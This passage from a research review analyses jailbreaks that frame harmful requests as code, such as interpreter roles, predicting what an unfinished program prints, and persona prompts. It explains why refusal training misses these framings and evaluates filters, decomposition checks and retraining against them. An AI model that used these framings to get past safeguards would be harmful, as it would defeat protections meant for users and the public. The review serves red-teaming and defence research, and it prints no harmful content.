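1. A chat model has learned to refuse as part of playing a particular character, the helpful assistant.
2. An instruction to be something else makes the model write as a different speaker.
3. A Python interpreter doesn't turn down a program because of its subject.

If these are true, a model with the interpreter role should refuse less often than a model that receives only the code.

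On the second position, the task does the work and the role is decoration. This argument also has three premises:

1. The question "what would this code print?" already calls for program output, and a refusal isn't program output.
2. Models take up that task without an assigned role.
3. The role sentence tells the model nothing further about what to write.

If these are true, deleting the sentence should leave the success rate about the same.

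A difficulty for the first position is that the role could make the attack fail more often. A real interpreter never refuses, but it would print `None` for the empty function, and a model that played the part faithfully would do the same. For the role to help, the model has to stop refusing as the assistant would while still using the assistant's knowledge of marigolds.

### What roles do to refusals

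The oldest evidence for the first position is the popularity of pretence. All but two of the 78 prompts that Liu and colleagues collected used some form of it, and many of those also relied on shifting attention or claiming special privileges. They think that assigning a role misleads the model more than assigning a task does. But they also point out that pretence is easy to write, which would make it common even if it worked no better. Their pretence category also includes supposed research experiments, which needn't give the model a role.

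*PersonaHate* (2026), a project that generates examples for research on hate speech, sent each of three models 3,400 direct requests and 3,400 requests with a persona. The persona requests lowered the refusal rate from 96.2% to 29.5% on GPT-4o mini, but only from 100% to 79.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 100% to 87.7% on Claude 3 Haiku. A keyword judge scored the responses, so harmless evasions counted as compliance.

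An assigned role can greatly reduce a model's refusals without making harmful replies much more common. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, started with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films. They repeatedly combined and rewrote the descriptions, keeping those that drew the fewest refusals. With the final persona, GPT-4o's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, but its rate of harmful replies rose only from 3.7% to 4.4%. This may be partly because the search selected for fewer refusals and ignored the content of the replies. Adding the persona to a persuasion-based attack had more effect, raising that attack's success rate from 54.6% to 71.2%.

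*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) comes closest to separating a role from the rest of a prompt. It tested a persona, a scenario and a suffix (text after the request) in different combinations on three families of open models. The persona alone raised the average rate of harmful replies by 3.7 percentage points, from 13.9% to 17.6%. Adding the persona to a prompt that already had the scenario and suffix raised the rate by 14.4 points, from 65.8% to 80.2%. How much a role matters can therefore depend on what else is in the prompt.

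Some of the effect may come from having any role at all. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked GPT-OSS 120B to divide points between members of two groups, a harmless task from social psychology. In one version, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona, 2.5% with a sentence describing it as warm and cooperative, and 1.9% with one describing it as sceptical and independent-minded. Opposite personalities reduced refusals by nearly the same amount, but Bose notes that a test with a name and no personality would be needed to tell whether any identity is enough.

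The content of the role matters in other cases. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusals on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that some demographic personas made models refuse harmless requests more often, though the choice of model mattered most and the task also had a strong effect.

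### Whether an interpreter is a different speaker

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for personas in the internal states of three open models. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, recorded its average internal state in each, and calculated

Assistant Axis = average state as the ordinary assistant − average state across the other roles.

A model's position along the resulting direction measures how much its current persona resembles the assistant. Prompts that assigned a persona likely to comply drew harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. When the researchers pushed the models' internal states towards the assistant end, harmful replies became significantly less common. This is good evidence for the first two premises of the first position, at least for personas such as a violent extremist.

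An interpreter may be a poor example of such a persona. Lu and colleagues found that internal states near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful replies, and that conversations about coding stayed near that end. They also list "debugger" among the roles close to the assistant. Models usually took on these roles while still identifying themselves as AI assistants. For example, when Qwen was given the debugger role and asked its name, it said it was Qwen.

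A role called "interpreter" was among the closest to the default assistant in two of the three models. The name is ambiguous. Nearby roles on the lists include "facilitator", "moderator" and "teacher", so the models may have been playing a person who translates between languages rather than software that runs code. If the software role is similarly close to the default assistant, the sentence assigning it probably does little to change the model's persona.

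A role may do more than switch refusal off. In one test in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a role-play prompt added a component to the model's internal state that was distinct from the one associated with refusal. Suppressing only the persona component left the attack with a 79.5% success rate, strengthening only refusal left it with 38.0%, and doing both left it with 17.5%. However, both steps were necessary only in models that aren't transformers, so the result may not apply to most chat models.

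### Attacks that assign no role

BreakFun is the strongest evidence for the second position, because it reached its high success rates without giving the model a role. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas attribute the interpreter-like behaviour to the hypothetical question about what the code would print. The prompt's introduction is meant to encourage the model's usual helpful persona, and removing it lowered the average success rate on three models from 94% to 86%. Appealing to that persona therefore seems to have helped this attack slightly, contrary to what the first position would suggest.

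BreakFun shows that the attack can work without an assigned role, but not that adding one would have no effect. The attack already had a 100% success rate on several of the models, so a role could not have raised it there.

The program-execution prompt that Liu and colleagues print also assigns no role, but it is weaker evidence because they don't report its results separately.

Ordinary coding benchmarks suggest that models will predict a program's output without being assigned a role. *CodeSense* (2025) and *CodeCrash* (2025) supply code and ask for the result. *SURGE* (2025) tells the model that it is an expert programmer and must return only the output. Degrave's terminal prompt also combined a role with an output-only rule. That rule could discourage refusals by itself because it leaves no room for an explanation, so the effect of such a prompt can't be credited to the role. The rule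 can be used without a role, as in *CodeCrash*, whose prompt forbids extra text but assigns no role.

### Attributing the answer to someone else

The Task-in-Prompt study tested a related technique, which Berezin and colleagues call depersonalisation. The prompt asks how another person would answer the request. The words are supposedly that person's, though the model doesn't take on their role, so if the first position is right, the model should refuse less often.

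Berezin and colleagues report that attribution generally raised success rates on four of their six models, while on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 it sometimes lowered them. Their appendix gives separate results for the prompts that used Python code. Averaged over the three levels of hints, these were:

| Goal | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o, with | Llama 3.2, without | Llama 3.2, with | Llama 3.1, without | Llama 3.1, with |
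|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit money | 23% | 0% | 18% | 11% | 93% | 93% |
| Film piracy | 32% | 30% | 10% | 5% | 54% | 93% |
| Self-harm | 3% | 19% | 2% | 39% | 12% | 42% |
| Abusive message | 41% | 21% | 31% | 91% | 61% | 90% |
| **Average** | **25%** | **17%** | **15%** | **37%** | **55%** | **80%** |

Attribution lowered the average rate on GPT-4o but more than doubled it on Llama 3.2, even though the rate there fell for two goals. Across all ten encodings, GPT-4o averaged 27% with or without attribution because large increases and decreases cancelled out.

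Berezin and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the more resistant models against well-known attacks of this kind, such as "Do Anything Now". That could explain why the rate fell for counterfeit money, but not why attribution raised it for self-harm on all three models in the table. The plain self-harm request was about the user, so attributing the answer to somebody else may have made the user seem less at risk. The first position's prediction holds for only some requests, even on the same model.

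Other changes of wording can matter as much. Liang and colleagues varied the fixed text around CodeMimicry's programs, without adding or removing an interpreter role, and measured the success rate on GPT-4o. It was 90% with the full wording, 72% with a paraphrase, and between 32% and 40% with three reduced versions.

### A comparison that would isolate the role

None of these experiments settles the question, because some vary the role and others ask for a program's output, but none does both. The Task-in-Prompt study combines code with depersonalisation, which names another speaker but doesn't tell the model to be an interpreter.

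A controlled comparison could use the garden assistant and its rule against marigold advice, so that a successful attack would harm nobody. Every prompt would begin in one of five ways:

| Opening | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The baseline |
| A neutral sentence of similar length | Whether any extra text has an effect |
| "Your name is Robin." | Whether any identity has an effect |
| "You are a tour guide." | Whether any role has an effect |
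| "You are a Python interpreter." | Whether this role has an effect of its own |

After the opening, the request would come either in plain English or as a program with a question about its output. Half of the prompts would also include an output-only rule. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 conditions. With 50 questions about marigolds and ten tries at each, the experiment would need 10,000 replies per model. The openings would go in the user's message, since an ordinary attacker can't change the system prompt. The model would have no tool for running code.

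The scoring would need to separate refusals, marigold advice, harmless evasions, and literal output such as `None` or an error message. If A is the share of replies that contain marigold advice, the effect of the role on code prompts is

A(code, interpreter role) − A(code, no role).

Subtracting the same difference for the plain-English prompts would show whether the role does more when there is code for it to act on.

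Suppose the code alone produced marigold advice 40% of the time. If adding the interpreter role left the rate at about 40%, the second position would be right for that model. A rise to 60% would favour the first position, unless the tour guide role produced the same rise, in which case any role would work. If the rate fell to 25% while `None` became more common, the model would be simulating the interpreter too faithfully for the attack to work.

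The experiment would need several wordings of each opening. CodeMimicry dropped 18 percentage points when paraphrased, so a difference of that size between one wording of each opening could come from the phrasing rather than the role. The experimenters would also ask the same questions about tulips, which the assistant is allowed to discuss, to check that any refusals were due to the subject of marigolds and not the odd format.

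A rule in the system prompt is an imperfect substitute for safety training because the rule is itself an instruction, and the role sentence might override it simply because it comes later. A second version of the experiment could avoid this by training a small open model to decline questions about marigolds and leaving the rule out of the prompt.

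## Why safety training misses requests framed as code

If a developer trains the garden assistant to decline questions about marigolds, it may still invent planting advice when a customer asks what `marigold_advice` would print, with or without an assigned role. Researchers have offered three explanations for this kind of failure. Wei and colleagues proposed two in 2023 for jailbreaks in general, and the third comes from the BreakFun study. The explanations overlap, and a single attack could involve all three.

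### Competing objectives

The first explanation is that refusing conflicts with other things the model has learned to do. It has three premises:

1. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests.
2. Some prompts turn a refusal into an implausible continuation or a failure to follow instructions.
3. On those prompts, the first two kinds of training can outweigh the third.

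Safety training seems to miss requests for a program's output because programs don't normally print refusals. To refuse, the model has to abandon a well-formed task.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective itself. Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Its objective was roughly

reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text),

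where the reward is a score for how much people would like the reply, and β and γ set the weight of the other two terms. Only the reward directly favours refusing. The other terms keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, so a refusal that would have been very unlikely before safety training carries a cost. A larger model trained on the same objective would face the same trade-off, which is why Wei and colleagues doubt that scale alone will fix the problem.

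They tested the idea with pairs of prompts on the 32 harmful requests described earlier. Telling GPT-4 to begin its reply with an enthusiastic opening succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting. A list of rules against the usual language of refusal succeeded 25% of the time, while the same list with its rules reversed never succeeded. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

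CodeMimicry depends on a similar instruction. When Liang and colleagues removed only the wording that told GPT-4o not to refuse, the success rate fell from 90% to 32%. Supplying the unfinished program with no instructions at all gave 36%. The difference is only two goals out of 50, so the other instructions apparently added nothing without the ban on refusals. Much of the attack's success came from telling the model not to refuse, which also works in plain English.

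The pressure to complete a task also appears outside code. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) examines harmful multiple-choice questions with no option to decline. This format can weaken refusals, and in some of the tests, letting a small model reason before answering gave little protection.

Ren and colleagues think that models learn a bias towards completing code during training, and that this bias takes priority over safety. To test this, they put a harmless sorting routine in front of the CodeAttack prompt. The success rate rose from 32% to 42% on the late-2023 GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% on Claude 2. Adding the same routine to plain requests left both models at 0%. These results fit competing objectives, but they fit mismatched generalization equally well, because the routine also made the prompt look less like ordinary language.

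Pressure to complete the task can explain why a model doesn't refuse, but not why it writes restricted content. This is the main problem with the explanation, because a model can often finish the task without writing anything harmful. An empty function correctly returns `None`, and a model asked to print an object with missing values could fill in harmless ones.

### Mismatched generalization

The second explanation is that safety training covers code less thoroughly than earlier training does. The text a model first learns from includes an enormous amount of code, so the model learns to follow instructions in code. The examples that teach it to refuse are fewer and mostly in ordinary language. If refusal doesn't carry over to code as well as instruction-following does, the model will understand a harmful request in code and answer it.

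Wei and colleagues illustrate this with Base64. GPT-4 complied with 34% of harmful requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, because it mostly couldn't read the encoding. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 complied with 9%, so the format of the reply contributed to the effect along with the unfamiliar input.

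The best evidence about code comes from a defence that worked much better against attacks in ordinary language. Liang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model before and after SafePath, a form of safety training for models that reason before answering:

| Attack | Form of the prompt | Before SafePath | After SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Ordinary language | 90% | 4% |
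| PAIR | Ordinary language | 82% | 8% |
| CodeMimicry | Unfinished program | 92% | 42% |

The three attacks had similar success rates before the training, but after the same training CodeMimicry was several times more effective than the other two, as mismatched generalization predicts. However, the attacks differ in more than their use of code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code.

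When Ren and colleagues varied the code in CodeAttack, its average success rate rose as the request looked less like a sentence, as described earlier. With the request in a string, switching from Python to Go also raised the rate on Claude 2 from 24% to 74%. Ren and colleagues attribute this to Go's smaller share of the code that models learn from, but C++, which they count among the popular languages, gave 72%. On Llama 3.3 70B, CodeMimicry scored between 96% and 98% in Python, Julia, Go and Java, although rates that high leave little room for a difference to appear.

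Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, narrow the explanation to cases where two prompts mean the same thing but differ in structure. They call a system safe across two structures if a safe response to a request in one guarantees a safe response to the same request in the other. They tested images, ciphers, languages and conversations of several turns, but not code. GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 10% of requests in plain text and to 50% when a colour-coded cipher spread the requests over several images. In a separate test on two of the image attacks, they had GPT-4o first rewrite each prompt in plain English and blocked those it then refused, which cut the success rate from 44% to 6%. The model could evidently refuse much of this content once it was in a familiar form.

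This narrower version fits CodeAttack well, because a request stored as a list of words keeps its meaning, but it fits an empty function less well. "How do I grow marigolds?" and "What does `marigold_advice` print?" have different correct answers, so a model that responds to them differently hasn't necessarily failed to generalize.

An unfamiliar structure doesn't always weaken refusals. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave harmful replies to 2% of text requests in English and to none in Welsh or Tamil. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests in the unusual image formats. Broomfield and colleagues suggest that ciphers may be more common in safety training than in pretraining data, which would lead models to refuse harmless requests as well. Mismatched generalization can therefore predict too few refusals or too many, depending on training data that outsiders can't see. Wei and colleagues acknowledge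 that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly because the leading models were proprietary.

### Harmful text as a by-product

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas argue that the harmful text in BreakFun appears as a side effect of a simulation. Their explanation can be put as three premises:

1. The prompt asks what harmless code would print, so the stated request is for the result of a simulation.
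2. The code leaves values blank, and the model has to invent them to give a full answer.
3. Safety training has taught the model to judge the stated request more reliably than the content it writes along the way.

For the garden assistant, the code might define a `PlantCard` with a blank field called `spacing`. The customer asks the assistant to print the card, and it fills in the number of centimetres as one detail among several. The field names indicate what belongs in the blanks, so this explanation accounts for the harmful content itself, which competing objectives left unexplained.

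Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas ablated their prompt, changing or removing one part at a time, on three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 12B.

| Version of the prompt | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 94% |
| No friendly introduction | 86% |
| One generic set of classes for every kind of harm | 74% |
| No step-by-step instructions | 72% |
| Neutral field names, such as `field_1` | 66% |
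| No class definitions | 35% |

Removing the class definitions had by far the largest effect. With neutral field names, the models often continued the simulation but filled the fields with harmless content. This suggests that the class definitions mostly affect whether a model takes up the task, while the field names affect what it writes. The study doesn't report refusal rates for each version, so this interpretation is based on reading the replies.

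The ablation supports the claim that the class definitions matter a great deal in this prompt, but it is weaker evidence for why they matter. The question is about what the code would print, so deleting the classes also makes the question less coherent, and the researchers didn't replace them with unrelated code of similar length. The 35% also doesn't measure how well plain requests would work, because the rest of the prompt was still there.

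The ablation is also purely behavioural, showing only how replies change with the prompt. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas say that the mechanism inside a model has not yet been tested. They report that safety classifiers, too, detect the harm more often after a model extracts the text from the code.

One objection to the by-product explanation is that BreakFun leaves its harmful goal in plain English, so a model that checked everything it read would have enough information to refuse. The explanation therefore depends on its third premise, that models judge the overall task more reliably than its contents. The ablation doesn't test this premise directly.

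*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used ordinary text to test whether models refuse a harmful aim that they have to piece together from fragments. After safety training with SafePath or another method, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was fully safe when it only had to retrieve a harmful request, but less reliable when it had to work out the aim. The training also raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePath and 36.4% with the other method. SafePath therefore missed some inferred aims as well as some requests framed as code, which suggests that unfamiliar syntax is only part of the problem.

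Two harmless tests could help to separate the explanations. In the first, the customer writes a direct question about marigolds as a comment in a program and asks the assistant to answer it. If code is the problem, this should get more advice out of the assistant than an ordinary question does. In the second, the customer asks the assistant to fill in a blank catalogue card written in plain English, which should get more advice than an ordinary question if by-products are the problem. None of the studies of code-based attacks described here made both comparisons.

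### What researchers found inside the models

Liang and colleagues looked for the failure in the internal states of Llama 3 8B. They collected 50 CodeMimicry prompts that had succeeded, 50 that the model had refused, and 50 harmless code prompts written by DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal state at the last token before its reply. Each layer of the network has its own state, which is a long list of numbers.

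They then computed a refusal direction. In words, they took the average state for refused prompts, subtracted the average state for harmless code, and scaled the result to a length of one. In symbols, for layer l,

r_l = (μ_l(refused) − μ_l(harmless)) / ‖μ_l(refused) − μ_l(harmless)‖,

where μ_l is the average state of a group of prompts at that layer and the double bars mean length. A group's score is the dot product

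score_l = μ_l(group) · r_l,

which measures how far its average state lies along the refusal direction.

A made-up example with two numbers per state shows the calculation. If the refused prompts average (4, 3) and the harmless code prompts average (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The refused prompts score 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, and the harmless ones score −0.2. If the successful prompts average (2, −1), they score 0.4, much closer to the harmless prompts than to the refused ones.

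The measured results had this pattern. In two-dimensional maps of the states, the three groups overlapped in the earlier layers. From layer 16 of 32 onward, the refused prompts formed a separate cluster, while the successful ones stayed mixed in with harmless code. The scores were consistent with this, and a repeat on Llama 3.1 70B, with only 27 refused prompts, gave a similar result. Liang and colleagues conclude that successful prompts fall outside the part of the model's internal space associated with refusal.

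Some of this separation is built into the method. The researchers sorted the attack prompts by whether the model refused them, then examined its state just before it responded. With randomness switched off, that state largely determines how the reply begins, so the two groups had to differ somewhere. The model also refused neither the successful prompts nor the harmless code, so those had something in common from the start. Plain-English attacks sorted the same way might well show a similar pattern. The results are therefore better evidence of where refusal becomes visible in the network than of why code avoids it.

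The 50 prompts the model refused were also harmful requests written as code, so its safety training must have applied to code at least partly.

A second experiment changed the internal states directly, a technique called activation steering. Liang and colleagues defined the steering direction as

s_l = (μ_l(refused) − μ_l(successful)) / ‖μ_l(refused) − μ_l(successful)‖

and added α × s_l to the model's state, where α sets the strength. Their text describes this direction as leading from refusal towards successful jailbreaks. The formula gives the reverse, because subtracting the successful average from the refused average produces an arrow that points towards refusal. The results fit the formula. As α increased, the model refused more of the prompts that had previously succeeded, and the effect was largest near layer 16. The error thus seems to be in the description and not in the experiment.

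Steering shows that changing the direction causes changes in refusal. But pushing a model towards refusal should make it refuse more whatever the prompt looks like, so the result doesn't show that the code kept the successful prompts away from that direction.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, avoid part of the selection problem by taking their directions from other prompts. They used 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones, all in ordinary language, to find two directions in Llama 3.1 8B. One tracks whether the model registers a request as harmful, and the other tracks whether it is about to refuse. They then measured successful prompts from three attacks:

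| Attack | Harmfulness signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do Anything Now" (role play) | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR (rewording) | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| CodeAttack (unfinished program) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

With CodeAttack, the model's state before the reply resembled its state for harmless prompts. This fits mismatched generalization better than competing objectives alone, under which the model should detect the harm and comply anyway, as it did with role play. The moderate signals during the reply suggest that the model detected some of the harm only after it had begun to comply. We would expect the same if harmful text emerged as a by-product.

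The comparison still includes only successful prompts, so low refusal signals are partly to be expected. The low harmfulness signal is more informative, but a direction computed from plain-language requests may be worse at detecting harm in code, even if the model represents that harm in some other way. A related reason for caution is that recent work cited in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found refusal spread over several internal features instead of a single direction. Neither CodeAttack nor CodeMimicry asks for a program's output, so nobody has yet made these measurements on a clear case of interpreter framing.

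### Facts that don't fit a simple gap in training

Harmful requests framed as code succeed at very different rates depending on the attack and the model. On the same 50 goals, Liang and colleagues measured success rates on Claude Sonnet 4 of 4% for CodeAttack, 24% for EquaCode, 70% for CodeChameleon and 90% for CodeMimicry. BreakFun's success rate varied widely between models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by far the most resistant. The simplest form of mismatched generalization, that developers taught models to refuse in ordinary language but not in code, doesn't explain this variation, because it implies that models should be open to harmful requests in any kind of code.

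Safety training that covers some harmful requests framed as code would explain this better than training that covers none. A developer may have trained a model on examples of one published attack, or on a broad range of harmful requests in code, and either could leave other forms uncovered. But partial coverage can explain almost any result if we assume enough separate patches, so testing this explanation requires specifying in advance which prompts should fail.

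Training on code is one such test. Liang and colleagues further trained Llama 3 8B on 500 attack prompts, made from 50 harmful goals, and 100 harmless code samples. CodeMimicry's success rate on 50 other goals fell from 90% to 62%. The explanation predicts some improvement, although most attacks still worked. The training set was small, and the result might be different with many more goals.

*When Choices Become Risks* reports a side effect of a similar approach with multiple-choice questions. Training only on harmful examples made the model refuse harmless questions in the same format, and adding matched harmless examples removed the problem while keeping the gain in safety. A model can evidently learn to associate refusal with a format instead of with harm. A model that resists code-based attacks could therefore be refusing partly because the code looks odd, which is another reason to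 test harmless prompts alongside harmful ones.

BreakFun's lower success rate on API models could come from broader safety training or from providers' filters, which have nothing to do with how well refusal generalizes. In the same study, the reversed-list version of CodeAttack, which required more skill at reading code, succeeded more often on the API models than on the local ones.

Lack of that skill also explains why Liu and colleagues saw ChatGPT fail in 2023, when it described a program instead of answering the question inside it. Those failures are consistent with mismatched generalization, which requires a model to be able to do the task.

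### Whether skill at code increases exposure

Greater skill can affect an attack in two opposite ways. A model has to understand a coded request before it can comply, but a model that understands the request may also recognise that it should refuse. Roughly,

chance of success = (chance of understanding) × (1 − chance of refusing once it understands).

Three invented garden assistants show how these could combine:

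| Assistant | Understands the program | Refuses once it understands | Gives marigold advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at code | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Good at code, little safety training | 90% | 10% | 81% |
| Good at code, thorough safety training | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The first and third assistants give advice about equally often, but for different reasons. Teaching the first one more about programming would make it less safe unless its safety training also improved.

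Several older results are consistent with the change from the first assistant to the second. GPT-4 could follow Base64 requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read, and it answered more of the harmful ones. The reversed-list version of CodeAttack succeeded 54% of the time on the smallest Llama 2 model and 70% on the largest. Wei and colleagues expected this problem to grow, since each new ability gives attackers another way to phrase a request. They argue for "safety-capability parity", in which safety mechanisms are as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't recognise a harmful request written in it.

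Understanding can also help a model refuse. On questions that Liu and colleagues classed as seeking harmful content, jailbreaks of all kinds succeeded 73% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% on GPT-4. They suspected GPT-4 was better at recognising what its output meant, though OpenAI could also have trained it more thoroughly.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this on a much larger scale in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, testing more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models with four attacks that imitate human persuasion and rewording. More capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak, and success fell quickly once a target scored higher than the attacker on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Four early Llama models were much more resistant than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy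 safety tuning.

That trend may not apply to code. Persuasion works less well on a model that can recognize it, but a model may need to be capable enough to understand a coded request before the request can work. More capable models also tend to be newer, so their developers have had longer to train them against known attacks. Wei and colleagues said that scale could make the mismatch worse if safety training didn't expand with it. The *aiXamine* results described earlier show that this isn't inevitable, since newer models can be both more capable and much more resistant to ciphers.

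A successful jailbreak may be more useful to an attacker when the model is more capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on multiple-choice biology questions under 28 jailbreaks. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Much of the difference came from ciphers, some of which Opus 4.5 could decode and Haiku 4.5 couldn't. These figures measure how well a model answers through a jailbreak, not how often it refuses, so they don't show that Opus is easier to jailbreak.

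BreakFun worked every time even on two 7-billion-parameter models, so it requires little coding skill from the model, and further improvement at code may make little difference to a model's vulnerability. Nearly all current chat models can probably follow this kind of prompt, so differences in safety training and filters should matter more than differences in coding skill.

Ren and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of coding skill directly when they compared Llama 2 70B with CodeLlama 70B, a version that Meta trained further on code. With the request in a string, CodeAttack succeeded 40% of the time on Llama 2 and 93% on CodeLlama. The rates were 90% and 93% with the words in a queue, and 70% and 82% with the reversed list. The attack succeeded more often on CodeLlama in all three versions, but the gap was large only with the string. Some of the difference may have another cause,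 because further training can weaken refusals generally and the study has no plain-request baseline for either model. A cleaner test would compare two copies of a model with the same safety training but different amounts of code training, using both plain and code-framed requests.

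## Detecting the pattern and defending against it

When safety training misses a request framed as code, a developer can still use software to check the prompt before it reaches the model, train the model further, or check the reply before the user sees it. Researchers have tried all three defences against attacks that involve code, and some cut the attacks' success rates sharply. But most of the tests used attacks that only resemble interpreter framing, and few measured how often the defence would block ordinary programming requests.

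### Filters that read the prompt

Berezin and colleagues tested three filters on their Task-in-Prompt attacks and on some older jailbreaks: a list of forbidden words, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and Prompt Guard, which looks for signs of a jailbreak. The table gives the share of prompts that each filter caught.

| Form of the request | Keyword filter | Llama Guard 3 | Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
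| Plain | 100% | 98% | 30% |
| Python code | 0% | 7% | 17% |
| Past tense | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| "Do Anything Now" | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The keyword filter was bound to score zero on the Python prompts because the attack replaces the words on its list. Llama Guard 3's 7% is more informative, since a classifier could in principle work out which word a short program spells. But it did just as badly on requests that ask about the past, which contain no code and hide no words. It therefore seems weak against unfamiliar phrasing in general, and training it on Python prompts would fix only part of the problem.

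BreakFun prompts state the harmful goal in readable English, which should make them easier to detect. In tests by Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, Llama Guard 4, a later version with 12 billion parameters, flagged 63% of BreakFun prompts and raised no false alarms on harmless and borderline prompts.

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable. This helps against attacks that append gibberish, but well-formed code isn't improbable. When Liang and colleagues put such a filter in front of eight models, CodeMimicry's average success rate fell only from 96% to 92.5%.

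SelfDefend, which uses a second language model as a detector, did far better. With GPT-4o as the detector, the average success rate fell to about 9%. Without the defence, CodeMimicry had succeeded on 90% of goals when GPT-4o was the target, so the same model could evidently recognise most of these prompts when asked to judge them instead of completing the code. Liang and colleagues don't report how many harmless programs SelfDefend would block.

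They also tried deleting comments and docstrings (descriptions in triple quotation marks) before the prompt reached the model. On three models, CodeMimicry's success rate fell from between 90% and 98% to between 20% and 26%, and CodeAttack's fell to 8% or less. CodeChameleon remained more effective, succeeding 58% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B.

The study doesn't measure how this affects ordinary coding requests, but the damage could be considerable. Programmers often describe a function in a docstring and ask the model to write the rest. If the docstring were removed from the earlier `write_poem` function, the model would see the function's name but not how long the poem should be, and a request to correct a misleading comment would make no sense.

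### Copying out the text first

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas also asked three small general-purpose models to judge whether BreakFun prompts were harmful. The models didn't have to answer the prompts, only classify them, and they still missed between 30% and 50%. The researchers then had each model follow a procedure called Adversarial Prompt Deconstruction:

1. Copy out every sentence and every string in the prompt, word for word, without the code around it.
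2. Judge each piece separately.
3. Flag the whole prompt if any piece is harmful.

Suppose a customer of the garden shop pastes in a program that defines a `PlantCard` and gives it the string "how to grow marigolds". The customer asks, "What would this program print?" The model copies out both the question and the string. The question is harmless, but the string is a request for forbidden advice, so the model flags the prompt.

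| Judge | Plain safety instruction | Procedure without copying | Full procedure | False alarms, borderline prompts | False alarms, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 70% | 77% | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| Ministral 8B | 50% | 61% | 91% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62% | 64% | 87% | 3% | 0% |

The first three columns of figures are detection rates, and the false alarms are for the full procedure. Copying accounts for most of the improvement. A likely reason is that a model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so after copying, it bases its verdict partly on the plain list it has just written.

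Because the rule flags a prompt if any single piece is judged harmful, false alarms become more likely as programs get longer. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless piece in 500 would flag about 6% of harmless prompts with 30 pieces, if its errors are independent. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas didn't test harmless prompts containing large class definitions like BreakFun's, where they expect false alarms to be most likely. They describe the procedure as a diagnostic, not a defence, and didn't try it against attackers who knew about it. The procedure also requires an extra model call before every reply, which is slow because the model repeats much of the prompt.

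A filter built on this idea would need to extract more than sentences and strings, because the program that calls `marigold_advice` mentions marigolds only in the function's name, which the procedure doesn't list.

### The argument from undecidability

Kang and colleagues argued in 2023 that input filtering has a limit that engineering cannot remove. They start from the halting problem, the result that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. The same limit applies to predicting a program's output.

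No filter can always tell whether a program will print a given word, such as "marigold". If one could, it could also tell whether any program that prints nothing will finish. We would add a last line that prints "marigold", and the new program would print the word only if the original program finished. No method can determine that for every program. Kang and colleagues suggest that prompts have the same property because models can follow programs, so sometimes the only way to find out what a prompt will produce is to run the model.

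The proof rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter could still be right about most of the prompts people actually send, and it could treat doubtful ones as suspicious. Spam filters also make mistakes, and people still use them. A model's reply has a maximum length, so a developer can always run the model and read the reply before releasing it. Kang and colleagues limit their claim to filters that don't run the model first.

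The failures measured so far don't seem to come from undecidability. BreakFun's programs contain no long computation to predict, yet Llama Guard 4 missed 37% of the prompts. A general-purpose model of the same size caught all of them once it had copied out the text. Detection depended on noticing a readable request among lines of code. The argument still holds in a more practical form, because attackers can keep finding new ways to phrase a request, and a filter trained on old phrasings may miss the new ones.

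### Retraining the model

Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on CodeMimicry prompts lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to 62%. On the same model, Liang and colleagues lowered the rate to 38% with representation bending and to 8% with circuit breakers, both of which act on the model's internal states.

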